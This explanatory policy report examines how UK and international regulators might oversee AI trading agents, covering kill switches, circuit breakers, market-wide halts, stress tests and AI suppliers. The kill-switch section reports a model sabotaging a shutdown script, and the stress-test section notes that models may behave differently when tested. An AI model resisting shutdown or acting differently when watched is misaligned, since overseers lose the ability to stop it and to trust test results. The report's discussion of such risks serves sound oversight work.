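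The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review shaped the FSB's advice on oversight. AI can check far more orders than people can, but this helps less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent.

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 orders a day and ten are wrong. A monitor built on a different model might catch nine of them. A monitor built on the same model might rely on the same false news report as the agent and catch only three. If either monitor also flagged 1% of the good orders, staff would get about 100 false alarms a day and might start to ignore them.

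The law firm Skadden argues in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the 12 practices, though voluntary, are likely to influence supervisors, and advises firms to compare their own controls with them. Parent (2026), writing for the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other trading firms, asked the FSB not to make the practices prescriptive. She also welcomed the FSB’s recognition that a firm can run risks by failing to adopt AI, for example if it gets worse at spotting fraud.

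Flexibility makes sense when a small insurer uses AI to summarise documents, but less sense for trading, where a firm can follow all 12 practices and still add to a crash. Suppose 30 firms each test an agent's plan to sell £5 million of the same bond, and every agent passes because its sale alone would lower the price by only 0.1%. If they all sell together, the price falls by at least 3%, and probably by more as buyers run out.

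### The rules for trading algorithms

Britain already has detailed rules for algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. The rules took effect as EU law in January 2018 and stayed in force after Brexit. The definition doesn't depend on the type of software, so it includes AI agents that trade shares on an exchange. It doesn't cover an agent that moves a customer's savings between banks.

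Firms must test an algorithm before using it and check that it will not contribute to disorderly trading. They must also block orders whose price or size is outside set limits, and restrict how many messages the algorithm can send to an exchange. If the algorithm repeats the same trade too many times, the system must stop it until a member of staff turns it back on. This control might have prevented most of Knight Capital's $460 million loss.

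A Citigroup error in May 2022 illustrates why the limits should block an order automatically. A trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. A pop-up window contained 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them all. Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices in several countries briefly dropped. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

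The order limits stopped more than half of a mistaken order that a person had approved. They would work equally well against an AI agent's mistaken order if it were far too large, but they would not stop 30 agents from each selling a normal amount.

### Kill switches

A kill switch immediately stops a particular system from acting. The 2018 rules require an algorithmic trading firm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one system without stopping the others. Exchanges must have a similar power over the firms that trade on them.

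Someone still has to notice the problem first. The 2018 text requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of an event. At the rate Knight Capital lost money, a firm would lose about $850,000 in five seconds.

The switch can't undo trades. Suppose an agent is told to buy £50 million of shares and has bought £40 million when its supervisor stops it. The firm cancels the last £10 million but still owns the £40 million, and if prices are falling, it must either sell at a loss or hold the shares and risk a bigger one. Stopping an agent halfway through a pair of trades can be worse. If it has bought shares but not yet made the trade that would protect the firm against a fall in their price, the switch leaves the firm more exposed than if the agent had finished.

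Kill switches can also harm the market if many firms use them at the same time, because sellers may be left with few buyers, as in the flash crash of 2010. An agent that buys when others are selling may be losing money while helping to steady prices. Its owner then has a good reason to turn it off, even though other investors would want it left on.

Some evidence also suggests that an AI model may interfere with a switch it can reach. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in seven of 100 tests, even though it had been told to allow the shutdown. The model is old and was doing maths problems, not trading. A firm can guard against such interference at little cost by putting the switch on the connection to the exchange, where the agent has no access.

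### Do circuit breakers stop a crash?

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading across a market when prices move too far or too fast. UK exchanges must be able to pause or restrict trading after a large price move. The London Stock Exchange does this share by share. If the next trade in a share would be at a price too far from its recent price, the exchange stops automatic trading in that share and holds an auction, usually for about five minutes. Traders enter the prices they would accept, and the exchange picks the price at which the most shares can change hands.

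The United States also has a circuit breaker for the whole share market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all the exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. A 7% fall halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

A pause works if it brings in buyers. In the earlier illustration of falling prices, an initial fall of 2% grew to 20% because each 1% fall caused a further fall of 0.9%. The first five falls total 8.2%, past the 7% limit. If buyers arrive during the pause and each 1% fall then causes a further fall of 0.5%, the total fall would be about 9.5%. If no buyers arrive, the market still falls by 20%, but 15 minutes later.

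The flash crash is good evidence that a pause can help, because futures prices began to recover after trading stopped for five seconds. The March 2020 halts are less clear evidence. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but on 16 March the S&P 500 still closed 12% lower, because investors had a real reason to sell that a pause could not remove.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and an early close after 7%. The market closed early on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January after less than half an hour. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, which economists call the magnet effect. The regulator suspended the system after four days.

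AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger or weaker. An agent can calculate exactly how close the market is to a halt, and if it needs cash by the end of the day, it should sell early. Many agents might reach that conclusion at the same time. But an agent does not panic, and 15 minutes gives it plenty of time to check whether an alarming news report is true.

A halt can also push selling into other markets. A fund that has to repay its investors but can't sell its shares may sell government bonds instead. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times. With many shares paused, investors could not tell what some funds holding them were worth, and a number of those funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Pausing one share at a time may therefore work badly when agents are selling everything at once.

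Bank deposits have no equivalent safeguard. A UK bank may delay a payment for up to 72 hours if it suspects a scam, but not because many customers' agents are withdrawing money at the same time. A general halt on withdrawals might stop a run, but it would also leave people unable to pay rent, and agents that expected a halt could withdraw earlier.

### A market-wide halt for faulty AI

In her June speech in Sintra, Breeden raised the possibility of a safeguard that could "limit or stop trading market-wide" when malfunctioning AI sends prices into free fall. She compared it to circuit breakers and kill switches but presented it as a question for research. She did not say who would order a halt or what would trigger it.

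One version would stop everyone from trading, as the US circuit breaker does. It would be simple and nobody would have to identify the faulty AI, but it would stop people and programs that were working properly. It would add little to ordinary circuit breakers unless it covered several markets at once or acted before prices had fallen far.

A more targeted version would stop only the agents that run on the faulty model. Firms already have to record which algorithm made a trading decision, but an algorithm's code number doesn't identify the foundation model it uses. The authorities would need an up-to-date list of each agent's model and version. They would also need to become confident, perhaps within minutes, that the model was faulty.

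Even then, the halt could backfire. Suppose that in the next hour investors want to sell £100 million of shares and buy £70 million. The table shows two possibilities for the agents running on the faulty model.

| What the agents were doing | Sell orders left after the halt | Buy orders left after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Selling £60 million and buying £10 million | £40 million | £60 million |
| Selling £30 million and buying £50 million | £70 million | £20 million |

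The halt removes the pressure on prices in the top row, but it makes the shortage of buyers worse in the bottom row, because the agents had been doing most of the buying. An authority would have to know what the agents were doing across the market before it stopped them. UK authorities could stop a New York fund trading in London, but they couldn't switch off its agents.

### Building public aims into an agent's objectives

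Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, such as keeping markets stable. This is meant to address misalignment like that of the trading agent in the earlier example, which earned an average of £13,800 a day by trading normally and £17,500 by selling into weak markets. Selling into weak markets raised the share of turbulent days from 2% to 5%.

A firm could deduct a penalty from the agent's score for every turbulent day. With a penalty of £125,000, the agent would score slightly more by trading normally (£11,300 a day) than by selling into weak markets (£11,250). A penalty of £100,000 would be too small to change its behaviour.

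But the agent can't control most turbulent days. It might learn to stop trading whenever markets look nervous, which would protect its score but remove a buyer when one was most useful. A penalty only on trades that push prices further in the direction they were already moving would be better targeted. But a pension fund sometimes has to sell in a falling market to pay its members, and its agent would have to weigh the members' interests against market stability.

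Firms would also be reluctant to go first. The agent in the example would give up £3,700 a day in profit, while rivals that kept the old objective would lose nothing and might still cause the turbulence. This is the externality problem the committee described in March, and it suggests the idea would need a rule covering all large traders. Supervisors would then have to check what an agent had learned as well as its instructions.

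Breeden told MPs in an April letter that the Bank's work on herding could explore how agents' objectives "should best take account of public policy objectives". Neither she nor the committee has proposed wording for such an objective.

### Simulating the whole system

Simulating many firms together could reveal problems that a firm's own tests miss. The Bank has already run such an exercise with people. In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in November 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, funds and other firms said what they would do in a severe ten-day market shock. The Bank combined their answers, worked out how their actions would affect one another and asked them to respond again.

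The exercise found a problem that no firm could have discovered alone. Some investment firms expected to borrow more from banks in the crisis than the banks planned to lend, so the firms would have had to sell assets. The Bank launched a second exercise in December 2025, but it is about private equity and private credit, not AI.

Breeden argued that AI makes this kind of exercise more important and should also change how the authorities run it. A copy of an agent could go through thousands of simulated crises in the days a person takes to answer a questionnaire. She suggested that the authorities might eventually use a "digital twin" of the financial system, a computer model that simulates how its participants affect one another. Project Logos is an early step towards this.

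MPs on the Treasury Committee asked for AI-specific stress tests. In reply, Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing and studying how AI investment might affect the economy. She did not promise a separate stress test for AI agents.

Such a test would need the agents that firms actually use. A trading firm might not want to give the Bank a copy of its most valuable software, and a simulation with publicly available models could miss the instructions and data that make a real agent sell. The firm could instead run its agent on its own computers and send the Bank only the trades it would make. That would protect the firm's secrets, but the firm and the Bank would have to repeat the test after major updates. Because some models behave differently in tests, a calm result would be weaker evidence of safety than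 an alarming result would be of danger.

### Which suppliers do the regulators oversee?

Firms also depend on the companies that supply their AI. The critical third parties regime, which Parliament created in 2023, lets UK regulators directly oversee a supplier whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, generally on the regulators' advice, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*.

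The Treasury has now designated nine critical third parties. The first four were cloud companies (units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle), whose designations took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. BlackRock is on the list as a supplier because other financial firms use its investment software.

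HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that regulators can demand information from these suppliers, assess how well they would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for them. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists scenario tests, self-assessments, staged incident reports and reviews by outside experts among the possible requirements. Designation does not mean regulators have approved a supplier, and firms remain responsible for their own use of it.

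Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their clouds, but regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole system. The regime is meant to deal with events such as a cloud failure that stops 40 banks' agents from working. It may not cover a developer's change to its model that makes those agents sell too quickly, because the cloud would still be working.

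This may be why the committee said in the Bank of England's November record that the regime would "only partially address" some of the dangers of the most advanced AI. The regulators are still assessing how much systemic risk AI providers pose.

The MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, but so far it has designated only cloud providers. A delay for AI developers is defensible while few firms rely on agents for payments or trading, since losing a model for a day would mostly slow office work and coding. The Treasury also intends to choose "only a small number" of suppliers in total, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. But firms could come to rely on a model before the Treasury can designate its developer, because designation involves gathering evidence and consulting the supplier. The reports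 that firms must make from March 2027 should help by showing regulators how many firms depend on the same supplier.

Until then, each firm has to negotiate with its AI supplier for the information it needs. To test an agent properly, a bank needs to know when the model changes, how it has failed in other tests and which safeguards the supplier has added or removed. A supplier may refuse because the details would help competitors or hackers. A large bank can threaten to switch suppliers, but a small building society probably has to accept the standard terms.

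The committee said all firms should have credible back-up and substitution arrangements for the vital services on which the financial system relies. Backing up an AI model is harder than backing up data because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. A bank would have to test its agent on both models and repeat the tests whenever either one changed. If 40 banks had chosen the same back-up, they would all switch to it at once. The second supplier might not have enough computing capacity for them, and if it did, their agents would become more alike while the market was under strain.
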